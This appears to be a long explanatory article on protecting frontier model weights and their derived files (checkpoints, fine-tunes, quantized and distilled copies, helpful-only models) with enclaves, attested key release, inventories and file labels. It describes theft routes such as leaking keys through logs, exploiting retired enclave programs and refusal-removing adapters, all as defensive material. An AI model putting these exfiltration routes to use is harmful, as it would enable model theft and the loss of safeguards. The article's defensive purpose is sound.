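# Protecting training checkpoints, fine-tunes and compressed copies of frontier models

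## What copies of a model a lab makes and what hardware isolation protects

A trained AI model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Whoever has both can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. A frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do at the time, is very expensive to train but cheap to run, so a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

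Developers and security researchers have worked on keeping weights inside hardware that even the machine's administrators cannot read. Most of that work concerns the finished model that customers use. A laboratory makes many other files before and after that one, and a thief could use most of them to recover the model or much of its ability. Any file computed from the weights is called a derived artifact.

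### The life of a model as a series of files

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes a very large body of text. A run uses thousands of processors for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way, so engineers save the weights at intervals and restart from the latest save. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. Restarting also requires the running values that the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight, maintains during training. A checkpoint together with these values is a training state, which usually takes up more space than the model itself.

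Pretraining, the first and longest phase, produces the base model. The base model can continue almost any text, but it has had little or no training in answering questions or declining requests. The lab then trains it further on smaller, selected datasets. Every resulting model is a fine-tune, including the public assistant and the trial versions that researchers compare and abandon. Sometimes engineers leave the base model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. An adapter is useful only with that base model or one close to it.

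Before release, the laboratory also wants to know what the model could do if someone misused it. Testers cannot measure this well with a model that refuses dangerous requests, so staff train a helpful-only model, which follows even dangerous instructions, and keep it for internal testing.

For the public service, engineers commonly make a quantized copy of the model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, perhaps eight or four instead of sixteen, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. A lab that also wants a cheaper product can train a smaller model to imitate the large model's outputs. This distilled model has its own weights but acquires some of the larger model's ability.

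All of these models compute intermediate values, called activations, while they process an input. Most activations are discarded within moments, but researchers who study a model's inner workings save some of them to disk. An activation file contains no weights, but it records values the weights produced from particular inputs. The laboratory also keeps backups of these files. When it retires the model, it switches off the service, but the checkpoints, the base model, the test variants and their backups remain on disk until someone deletes them.

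### Encryption, isolated hardware and the release of keys

Encryption makes data unreadable without the right key. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a stolen disk can't be read without the key, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network. Both are routine. Encryption in use, which protects data while a processor is working on it, is much harder because a processor normally has to read numbers to calculate with them. Inference, the running of a trained model to get an answer, requires full access to the weights. Techniques for calculating on encrypted data exist, but in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on this problem, the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged them too immature for models as large as frontier models. The weights therefore sit unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and on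 an ordinary server anyone who controls the operating system can read them there. Plaintext access is the ability of a person or program to read a file's contents unencrypted.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor, or of an accelerator such as a GPU, whose memory the machine's operators and operating system cannot read. Hardware enforces this barrier because one piece of system software can always disable another. Debugging tools that normally let an engineer inspect a running program do not work inside the enclave. Large models run on accelerators, which are separate from the main processor, so the protection must cover the accelerator and the data passing to and from it. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a guide from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, lists NVIDIA's Hopper generation and later as examples of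 chips that support this.

The owner of the weights, who may be far from the machine, also needs to know that the enclave is real and what program is running in it. The hardware provides this information in a signed statement called an attestation. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if the software changes, and signs it with its own secret key. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts isolated memory as confidential computing only if another system checks the attestation. Without that check, sensitive data could be sent to a machine whose protection is outdated or badly configured.

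The usual check is attested key release, a rule by which a key service hands over a decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches an approved list. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, a server that is about to run a model gets its key roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. The key service holds the key.
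2. The server starts an enclave with a small loader program, which contains no secrets and which outsiders can therefore inspect. The loader fetches the encrypted weights but cannot yet read them.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that includes the public key, and the enclave sends it to the key service.
4. The key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
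5. The enclave, which alone has the private key, recovers the weights' key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The server's operating system relays all these messages but has access only to encrypted data. If an engineer changes the loader to write the decrypted weights to disk, the loader's fingerprint changes and the key service rejects the key request, unless the engineer can also edit the list of approved fingerprints.

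The Consortium acknowledges that this protection has limits. A TEE does not protect against flaws in the software inside it, and it does not stop every physical attack. The fingerprints mostly describe the software at launch, so attestation will not reveal a later break-in. A TEE also does not automatically restrain the laboratory's own administrators. Many protected virtual machines still allow remote logins, which an administrator can use to change the running system without changing its attestation. The Consortium says the design greatly reduces insider risk only where engineers have removed these logins and tied each key to the exact application that needs it.

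### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much of this protection a laboratory needs depends on which attackers it expects. Much of the later work uses the scale from RAND's report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They also described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably be enough to protect against attackers in the class with the same number. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures each level adds to protect the weights themselves.

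| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Encryption on a best-effort basis, access limits, an access log |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Strong encryption at rest and in transit, keys in a key service, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | A few central stores, and software interfaces that make copying hard even for authorised staff |
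| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

OC5, RAND's top class, is far above the others. RAND describes it as roughly a thousand specialists working for years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

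RAND presented the levels as a rough means of calibration, not as a standard for companies to comply with. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND believed that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The scale has stayed in use, however, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) targets its highest level.

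RAND's security levels don't cover threats from employees until SL3, although RAND ranked employees among the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A researcher with read access to the weights doesn't need to break in, and the command that steals a checkpoint may be the same one that starts a legitimate experiment. Encryption at rest doesn't stop someone whose job includes using the key.

Outsiders can also gain an insider's access. An attacker who takes over an engineer's laptop acts with the engineer's permissions, so RAND expected measures against insiders to work against impostors too. Recruiting an employee may be easier than it sounds, because the recruiter can lie about who is asking. In RAND's examples, a recruiter might persuade an employee who finds the company too secretive, or one who thinks AI is advancing too fast, that handing over information serves that belief. A capable intelligence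 service can train candidates for years and have them apply for sensitive jobs. RAND also attributes a large part of insider risk to people who make honest mistakes.

### The files outside the enclave

Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic limited their design to inference, excluding training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. They noted that "insecure backups of the model weights may defeat their confidentiality." The same reasoning applies to most of the files created while a model is developed and used. In the server example, the enclave protects the serving copy from the moment the key arrives, but if the last training checkpoint is stored unencrypted on a research cluster, a thief can steal that instead.

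Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly consider the step just before inference. If the laboratory finishes the model outside a TEE, the weights exist there unencrypted before they are prepared for the enclave. They suggest two remedies but develop neither. The laboratory can harden the training machines and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version exists, or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the result before it leaves. The second remedy fits their suggestion elsewhere in the paper that, for models needing SL4 or above, a laboratory might keep the weights out of its own direct reach from initial pretraining onward.

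Destroying a copy is easier than isolating it, but suits only files that nobody needs again. A lab still needs its base model, because the next fine-tune starts from it, and researchers return to old checkpoints to see how a behaviour developed. The lab could keep these files encrypted, but it would have to decrypt them to work on them, and doing that on an ordinary server would expose them again. Files still in use therefore tend to need hardware isolation.

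RAND's 38 routes to theft include less secure copies of sensitive data, such as training checkpoints, backups and researchers' local copies. Teams make some of these copies deliberately, but security staff never learn of them or never secure them properly. Others are temporary copies that researchers forget. RAND's precedents are ordinary data breaches rather than thefts of weights, so they show how organisations lose track of copies but not how often AI laboratories do. Uber kept backups of user data in a less secure environment outside its production systems, and attackers found them. A thief took a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million people. The nearest case to an AI laboratory was in 2023, when an overly broad access token at Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations containing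 keys and passwords.

Later work still treats a model as one file to some extent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights with research ideas, which spread through documents, code and people's heads and cannot be isolated "as a single digital artifact". The contrast is fair for one set of weights at one moment, but much less so for a model over its whole life. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for trained models, and it too is about the stage at which a model answers requests.

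*Securing AI Model Weights* considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, the laboratory's internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation. An inference enclave could serve the last three, but laboratories create most derived artifacts during training and research. For all five environments, RAND asked laboratories, starting at SL2, either to prevent copies that break their storage rules or to search their networks for them regularly.

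## Listing the copies and ranking them by what a thief would gain

Security staff cannot encrypt, isolate or delete a file they don't know about, so the work starts with an inventory of every file computed from the weights the laboratory wants to protect.

Published guidance covers parts of such a list. A RAND table of security controls, separate from the report on securing weights, recommends a centralised inventory with access control, but only for production models, which leaves out most of what a laboratory creates during training and research. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission says its security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to ASIS International,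 an association of security professionals, under the Code these providers should keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store model parameters. With only that registry, security staff would know where weights are, but not which weights they are, who can open them or when to delete them.

### What an entry records

Suppose engineers have made a 4-bit copy of a model for the public service. Its inventory entry names the 16-bit original it came from and the job that converted it. The entry lists every place the copy is stored, including backups, and every person and program that can read it unencrypted. It also identifies the decryption key and sets an expiry date, when someone must either delete the file or justify keeping it.

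The parent field is most useful after something has gone wrong. If testers find that a model is more dangerous than they thought, or investigators find that someone has stolen it, staff can follow the parent links to every file that needs the same attention. The key field shows which files a single lost key would expose.

A list of the people who can read a copy can easily miss some of them. A program may run under one account that a hundred engineers can use, and anyone who can change the program's code can in effect read whatever it reads. RAND therefore counts access to such code as a sensitive interaction, along with direct access to the weights.

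A complete inventory would also help a thief, who could use it to find copies that are small and widely accessible. So the laboratory has to restrict and log access to the inventory too.

### Finding copies that nobody listed

Some copies will be missing from the list at first, and people will keep making new ones. Staff can find many of them by comparing the list with storage scans, job logs and backups.

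A storage scan searches disks and cloud storage for files that look like weights. Matching fingerprints finds only exact copies, because converting a file to 4 bits or splitting it into pieces changes the fingerprint. A better scanner also reads the start of each file, where common weight formats list the names and dimensions of the model's matrices, and flags any unusually large file. It will still miss a copy encrypted with a private key, since that looks like random data, and a size filter set for terabytes will miss an adapter. The scanner also needs protection, because an attacker who took it over could read every disk.

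Job logs cover some of these gaps. The software that assigns work to processors can record what each job read and wrote. If a job read a listed file and saved a new one, the new file should be listed too. Checking the logs this way finds conversions, fine-tunes and abandoned experiments whatever the files are called, even if someone later encrypted them. RAND recommends that laboratories at SL2 and above log all sensitive interactions in a system that accepts new records but no edits, so an insider can't remove the record of a copy.

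Backup software typically copies whole disks on a schedule, so a checkpoint deleted today may survive in last week's backup. Staff should therefore compare the backup catalogue with closed entries in the list as well as current ones. Backups help a laboratory recover from sabotage or accidental loss, but they are also extra copies to protect from theft. The RAND control table, which recommends regular backups of weights, nonetheless lists model theft among the threats they mitigate.

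If a scan doesn't find a listed copy, someone may have deleted the file without recording it, or moved it somewhere the scan doesn't reach. Scans cover only the machines a laboratory manages, so it has to prevent copies from reaching places such as a researcher's personal laptop or private cloud account. From SL2 onward, RAND allows weights only on servers. ASIS International reports that the EU Code requires providers to prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices.

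At SL3, RAND confines weights to a few central stores. Anyone who needs a full copy, for example to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval can create an inventory entry, so an unlisted file is evidence that someone broke the rules.

Automatic saves don't fit this procedure well. A training run that saves its state every four hours for 60 days produces 360 files, and no executive can approve each one. The training software would have to write the entries itself, under one approval for the whole run.

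### How large the files are

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Real models are roughly similar in size. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes.

A training state commonly stores four numbers per parameter: a 2-byte working copy of the weight, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages. One average tracks recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weight to fit the training data, and the other tracks their squares. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the model. All 360 saves would fill about 5,000 TB, so storage alone gives the laboratory a reason to delete most of them.

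Adapters are far smaller. A widely used kind leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, the length of whose narrow side is called the rank. For a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, a rank-16 adapter consists of a 16,384 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 16,384 matrix. Together they hold 524,288 numbers, 1/512 of the 268,435,456 in the full matrix. If the invented model consisted entirely of such matrices and each had such an adapter, the adapters would hold about 2 billion numbers in total.

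| File | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Final model, 16 bits | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Helpful-only model, 16 bits | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Training state, early or late in the run | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 TB |
| Quantized copy, 4 bits | 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes | 0.5 TB |
| Distilled model with 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | 30 billion × 0.5 bytes | 15 GB |
| Full set of rank-16 adapters, 16 bits | 1 trillion ÷ 512 × 2 bytes | about 4 GB |

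A thief needs to copy less data than these sizes suggest. RAND advises laboratories to assume that an attacker copies only 4 bits of each weight, because 4-bit versions of models perform decently. Someone with access to the training cluster could discard the optimizer's numbers, round the weights and copy 0.5 TB instead of 14 TB.

Many large models are also mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only some of the weights. RAND thinks that part of such a model, perhaps 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities. For the invented model at 4 bits, that would be 125 GB. RAND therefore suggests assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. Any estimate of how long a thief would need to copy a model out under an egress limit should use the smaller size.

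### Five questions for ranking the files

No laboratory can secure several hundred files at once, so it needs an order. Five questions give a workable one:

1. How much of the model's capability does the file keep?
2. Are safeguards missing from it?
3. How small is the smallest useful part of it?
4. How many people can read it?
5. How soon does it lose its value to a thief?

Capability and missing safeguards determine how much harm a theft could do. The file's size and the number of people who can read it affect how easy the theft would be, and how quickly it loses value determines how long the laboratory has to guard it. The table applies these questions to the invented model. Its column on readers assumes that the laboratory controls access only by team.

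| File | Capability kept | Safeguards | Smallest useful part | Likely readers | When it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | All | Present | 0.5 TB or less | Serving and research staff | When an equally capable model is public |
| Helpful-only model | All | Refusals missing | 0.5 TB or less | Safety testers | As for the final model |
| Training state at 95% of pretraining | Most of the base model's | Largely missing | 0.5 TB or less | Training engineers, automated jobs | Somewhat before the final model |
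| Training state at 5% of pretraining | Little | Largely missing | 14 TB, to resume the run | Training engineers, automated jobs | Quickly, once public models are a better start |
| Quantized copy | Most | As in its parent | 0.5 TB or less | Serving staff | As for its parent |
| Distilled model | Unknown until tested | Depends on its own training | 15 GB or less | Product teams | When public small models catch up |
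| Adapter set | None without the base model | Can remove refusals | 4 GB or less | Research staff | When nobody can get the matching base model |

The helpful-only model and the quantized copy belong at the top. The helpful-only model keeps the full capability without the refusals. The quantized copy is already compressed, so a thief doesn't have to run a conversion job that might show up in the logs. A quantized copy of the helpful-only model would rank above both. The final model and the late training state come next.

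The distilled model would fit on a memory stick, but it is harder to rank because its rank depends on a test result the laboratory may not have. An adapter that removes refusals is harmless by itself but becomes dangerous if the base model leaks, so the laboratory should give it the same rank as the base model until there is a reason to lower it.

Checkpoints are hard to rank because their size stays the same throughout the run while their capability grows. A language model's ability to predict text generally improves quickly at first and then more slowly, so by that measure a checkpoint from well before the end can be close to the finished base model. But a particular dangerous skill might develop differently. For example, a model might fail at a task with many steps for most of the run and start succeeding near the end. To know when its checkpoints become dangerous, a laboratory has to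 test some of them during training.

A thief with a training state can also finish the run. If costs accrue evenly, then at GPT-4's training cost of $78 million, finishing would cost about $4 million from a state stolen at 95 percent and about $74 million from one stolen at 5 percent. The thief would need the training data, the code and a large cluster. Few attackers besides a rival developer or a state have those, but anyone who can run a large model could use the weights in the late training state without further training.

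RAND's SL3 measures cap the number of people with access to the weights. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The caps are probably best read as order-of-magnitude guides.

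How long a model stays valuable to a thief depends on who the thief is. A competitor loses interest once better models are on sale. Someone who wants help with a weapon can still get it from the old model, so its theft stops mattering only when an equally useful model is free to download. For that reason, RAND excludes models with public weights from its recommendations.

### The lineage rule and the capability rule

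Staff can use a ranking to decide where to start, but they still need a rule for which files must have the strongest protection. There are two competing options.

Under the lineage rule, everything computed from a protected model inherits its protection. Staff can apply the rule from the inventory's parent field as soon as a file exists, without running a test or predicting what a thief might do with an adapter or a set of activations. Similarly, under government secrecy rules, a document that draws on classified material normally carries the marking of its source.

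Taken literally, though, the rule covers far too much, because every answer the model sends to a customer and every test score is computed from its weights. A laboratory has to exempt ordinary outputs, but a distilled model is trained on those outputs, so it would be exempt too. The laboratory could fix this by exempting the outputs but not any model it trains on them in bulk. Even then, the rule would cover toy models that a researcher distils for a quick experiment and that are less capable than models anyone can download.

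The rule also misses files that matter. If the laboratory designates only the final model as protected, the checkpoints and base model that came before it inherit no protection. To cover them, the laboratory has to designate the whole training run or extend protection to a model's ancestors as well as its descendants. The rule does not cover a dangerous model that engineers build by fine-tuning an unprotected one, either. The first protected model in a family has no protected parent, so someone has to designate it on other grounds, most obviously its capabilities.

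The capability rule protects only models that pass a danger threshold. The main example is the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which defines "covered models" as frontier models that pass capability thresholds the organisation itself designates. Systems with direct access to covered models run in weight enclaves, and lower-risk models may run outside them. The EU Code similarly exempts models that are less capable than one whose parameters are publicly available.

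The best argument for this rule is that researchers would work much more slowly if every small model had to be kept in a weight enclave, where the draft prohibits interactive coding and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs. The draft also relies on having models outside the enclave. To save outgoing bandwidth, it suggests that a covered model could send out high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere on the isolated network.

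The draft has no separate rule for checkpoints, fine-tunes or quantized copies. Version 0.1 concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, so the omission may not be deliberate. Still, it is unclear whether a 4-bit copy of a covered model is covered automatically or whether the organisation must judge it again as a new model. Many derived files would start out protected, because training and fine-tuning a covered model happen inside the enclave. The difficulty would come when someone asked to move a file out. A distilled model, however, could be trained outside the enclave, because training it requires only the larger model's outputs. Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the critical assets because an adversary could use them for distillation. They also say that their cap on outgoing data assumes covered models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary,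 and that otherwise an organisation needs other controls. A 15 GB distilled model that passed the threshold for coverage might well not fit that assumption.

A capability threshold also has weaknesses. Some files, such as activation files and adapters without their base model, have no capability to measure on their own. A checkpoint may score below the threshold even though a thief could raise it above the threshold with another week of training. A fine-tune that refuses dangerous requests will also score low unless testers first remove the refusals. The organisation that sets the threshold would also bear the cost of protection, so a laboratory in a hurry has a reason to set it high.

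### What it would cost to test every derivative

The capability rule seems to require testing every derived file. If the test suite for the invented model has 1,000 tasks that each use 100,000 tokens, testing one file takes 100 million tokens. At RAND's rate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, that costs under $500. Testing all 360 training saves would cost under $180,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

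Labour costs more than computing. Specialists have to train each checkpoint until it attempts the tasks, give it suitable tools and check whether a failure reflects the model or the test. If that takes one specialist two weeks per file, 360 files take 720 weeks, or nearly 14 years of work. These figures are invented, and automation could reduce them greatly, but a laboratory could test everything only if testing needed far less labour relative to computing. Untested files still need some status, and RAND suggests that laboratories might protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. For derived files, that amounts to the lineage rule with exemptions.

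That arrangement needs far fewer tests, because the laboratory tests a file only when somebody wants to move it out of protection, which for most checkpoints will never happen. It can also reuse some results, because quantizing a model doesn't normally add ability. If the original falls well below the threshold, its 4-bit copy probably does too. Fine-tunes need their own tests because further training can add skills the original lacked. Each exemption should have an expiry date in the inventory, since researchers may later find ways to draw more ability from the same weights.

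## Encrypting every derived file so that only approved code can open it

An inventory entry can record who may read a file, but it doesn't enforce that limit. To enforce it, a laboratory can encrypt each file as a program creates it and release the key only to programs running in a TEE that it has approved for that file. Checkpoints, fine-tunes and compressed copies are harder to protect this way than a finished model that answers requests, because the programs that make them must write weights as well as read them.

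### A separate key for each file

The usual method is envelope encryption. A program encrypts the file with a random data key, and a key service then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a master key. The laboratory can leave the encrypted file in ordinary storage, since a thief would need the data key to read it and the master key to unwrap the data key. The master key stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that wraps and unwraps other keys on request without revealing its own. The HSM processes only the data key, which is 32 bytes (256 bits) whether the file is a 4 GB adapter set or a 14 TB training state.

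Using separate keys for different copies of a model limits the damage from losing one key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with the same key. They also note that every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and that weights are large enough to reach it. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message, so a program has to split a 2 TB model into at least 30 pieces and give each piece a number that it never reuses with the same key.

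Separate keys also make deletion more reliable. If the key service keeps the only copy of a wrapped data key, staff can destroy that copy and make the file unreadable everywhere, including in forgotten backups. This fails if the wrapped key is stored alongside the file, as it often is, because backups then contain both and the master key can still unwrap the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could store a stolen encrypted copy until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

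Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the key policy and decrypt them. A service on the laboratory's own machine avoids that risk, but the laboratory has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the master key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the laboratory would have to keep one running continuously to preserve the key. This is a serious weakness for an archive of checkpoints, since losing the master key means losing every file it protects. For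 an archive, a hardware security module (HSM) under the laboratory's own control seems more practical, even if it doesn't meet RAND's wording.

### How a job gets a key

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* documents a key-release procedure that uses open-source components. It has the same outline as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design for an inference server, but divides the checking among several components. The job runs in a small protected virtual machine (a software-defined computer with its own operating system) with one or more GPUs attached. An agent inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from both the CPU and the GPU and sends it to a key broker outside. The broker passes the evidence to a separate attestation service, which applies the owner's policy and can forward the GPU's evidence to a checking service that NVIDIA runs. If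 the evidence passes, the agent gets a token and uses it to request a particular key, which the broker delivers to the program in the virtual machine.

The broker needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. A genuine CPU with an ordinary GPU would expose the weights as soon as they reached the GPU, and the GPU's evidence alone doesn't identify the program that will use the weights. A laboratory on an isolated network couldn't call NVIDIA's checking service, so it would have to run that check locally and bring in new reference values by hand.

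Several companies sell versions of this procedure, and the two descriptions here are the sellers' own. Fortanix (2025) announced an on-premises system in which an HSM releases keys after a combined check of the hardware. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, announced in October 2026 that customers could keep their keys in their own HSM and require attestation before releasing them.

The protection is only as good as the policy the attestation service applies. A weak policy approves only a machine image, the standard software a server starts with. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes that a data centre may have many identical servers waiting for work, all with the same fingerprint. If the policy checks only that fingerprint, any program later started on one of those servers can get the key. For derived files, the policy should name the exact program and its settings, the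 files it may open and the kind of file it may create.

Engineers also need to update the policy as programs change. If they retire a program because of a flaw but leave it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The policy must reject debugging modes too. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a development mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables the GPU's performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing.

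Removing a program from the list doesn't take a key back from a job that is already running. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so staff also have to stop the job. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs it. That would suit a helpful-only model that testers use occasionally, but not a training run that needs a new key every four hours.

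### Why the program can't be trusted with its own output

A TEE prevents outsiders from reading a program's memory, but it doesn't restrict what the program writes. NVIDIA explicitly excludes storage and network connections from its architecture's protection and tells developers to secure these themselves. A program that can read the weights can therefore write them to an ordinary disk unless something else prevents it.

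In an inference service, reviewers can deal with this problem by reading the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the program do nothing with the weights beyond what inference needs. The program should output text, so any code that writes out weights is clearly wrong. But training, fine-tuning and conversion programs normally write out weights, so reviewers can't forbid it. They would have to check thousands of lines of code, which researchers change often, to establish that every copy goes to the right place in the right form.

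The laboratory can avoid much of that work by taking encryption out of the program's control. Inside the TEE, the program writes to what looks like an ordinary folder, and a separate component encrypts everything in that folder before it leaves protected memory. This component is small and rarely changes, so reviewers can study it closely. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar rule for accelerators. An accelerator must block the host computer from accessing the accelerator's memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting the results before restoring access.

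Each new file needs a label as well as encryption, because encryption alone doesn't determine who can open it. The label records which protected model the file came from and which programs may open it. When a job creates a file, the key service makes a new data key and gives the key the label of the file that the job read. This lets software enforce the lineage rule. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised a similar rule for US military computers, under which a program that can read secret data may not write to a less secret file.

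Some jobs read several protected files. A researcher might average the weights of a helpful-only model, which only safety-testing programs may open, with those of a fine-tune that any research program may open. The result should carry the stricter label because it contains part of the helpful-only model. The encrypting component should also tie the label to the file, which AES-GCM can do by including the label in its tampering check. Decryption then fails if someone has changed the label.

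The program shouldn't handle the keys either. In the last step of NVIDIA's documented procedure, the program that runs the model receives the decryption key. If the encrypted model is in ordinary storage, a thief may already have a copy and need only the 32-byte key. A dishonest or compromised program could hide the key in one line of a log. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of 0.5 TB for months wouldn't stop the key from getting out. The small component should therefore decrypt the inputs as well as encrypt the outputs, and pass only the decrypted data to the program. The program also shouldn't choose the key for its output, since it could choose one that the thief already knows.

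Under these rules, everything a job writes becomes secret, including its error messages and the chart that tracks training progress. The Consortium acknowledges that tightly locked systems restrict logs, which makes it harder to keep services running. Engineers who can't see why a job failed will press for exceptions, and a general exception for logs would again let model weights leak out. At 1 megabyte per second, a free-form log could carry a 4-bit copy of the invented model in about six days.

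A laboratory instead needs a separate, narrow step for releasing information unencrypted. The SL5 draft builds on American security controls that call for "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" to change the labels on information. For routine results, the release program could accept only a fixed list of numbers, such as the training error at each step, and record every release. A person should have to approve anything larger or less structured. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that two people authorise sensitive operations on protected models, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

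### An example: converting a model to 4 bits

Suppose engineers convert the invented 1-trillion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4. The job reads the 2 TB original and some sample text to measure how much the rounding changes the model's answers. It writes the 0.5 TB copy, some temporary files and a short report on the errors that rounding caused. The job needs four permissions.

| Permission | Why the job needs it | How the laboratory limits it |
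|---|---|---|
| Read the 16-bit model | To get the weights | The key service approves only this version of the program with these settings |
| Create a file with the same label | To save the 4-bit copy | The key service makes the key and copies the label |
| Write temporary files | To hold parts of the model that don't fit in memory | The key exists only in protected memory and disappears when the job ends |
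| Send a report to the release program | To tell engineers whether the conversion worked | The report contains only set numbers, takes up at most 10 KB and goes into a log |

A fifth permission, to write unencrypted files to ordinary storage, would leak the model. An engineer might add it innocently, for example because an older program on the public service can't open encrypted files. The hardware would still be genuine and the conversion program still on the approved list, so the key service would release the key as usual. Its log would show a normal conversion, while 0.5 TB of readable weights sat on an ordinary disk. An open network connection from inside the TEE would be just as dangerous.

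If an engineer changes the output location in the program itself, the key service will reject the program until someone approves it. But many programs read the location from a separate settings file, which a basic fingerprint doesn't cover, so a change there could go unnoticed. The Consortium says that Confidential Containers, the open-source project behind NVIDIA's architecture, measures both the program and its configuration before a job starts. A laboratory should use that feature and specify the output location in the approved configuration.

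An attacker who controls the machine that turns source code into a working program can insert malicious code that a review of the source would miss. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this build machine as an attractive target because the inserted code would run with access to decrypted weights. They recommend a build process that always produces the same program from the same source code, so that a second party can build it independently and compare the two versions. Encrypting files so that only approved code can open them also gives the people who write the approved programs and policies much of the power that used to come from direct access to the files.

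The 10 KB report could hold only 20,000 of the model's trillion 4-bit numbers, too few to be useful. But it could hold about 300 keys, so keeping keys away from the conversion program matters even with a tight limit on the report. The laboratory should also restrict repeated releases, since someone could run the job many times and request different numbers each time. A limit on the total released for each model would catch this better than a limit on each job.

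When the job finishes, the key service has a record of the new file, its parent and the program that made it. That record can serve as the inventory entry. The laboratory then approves the serving and testing programs to open the 4-bit copy. The conversion program's work is done, so it doesn't need permission to read the copy again.

### What present hardware guarantees

NVIDIA first offered this protection on GPUs with its Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a Hopper system can place eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine but leaves the fast links between them unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says Rubin, the third generation, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit. A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, so even with Rubin the laboratory would need to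 encrypt the traffic between racks separately.

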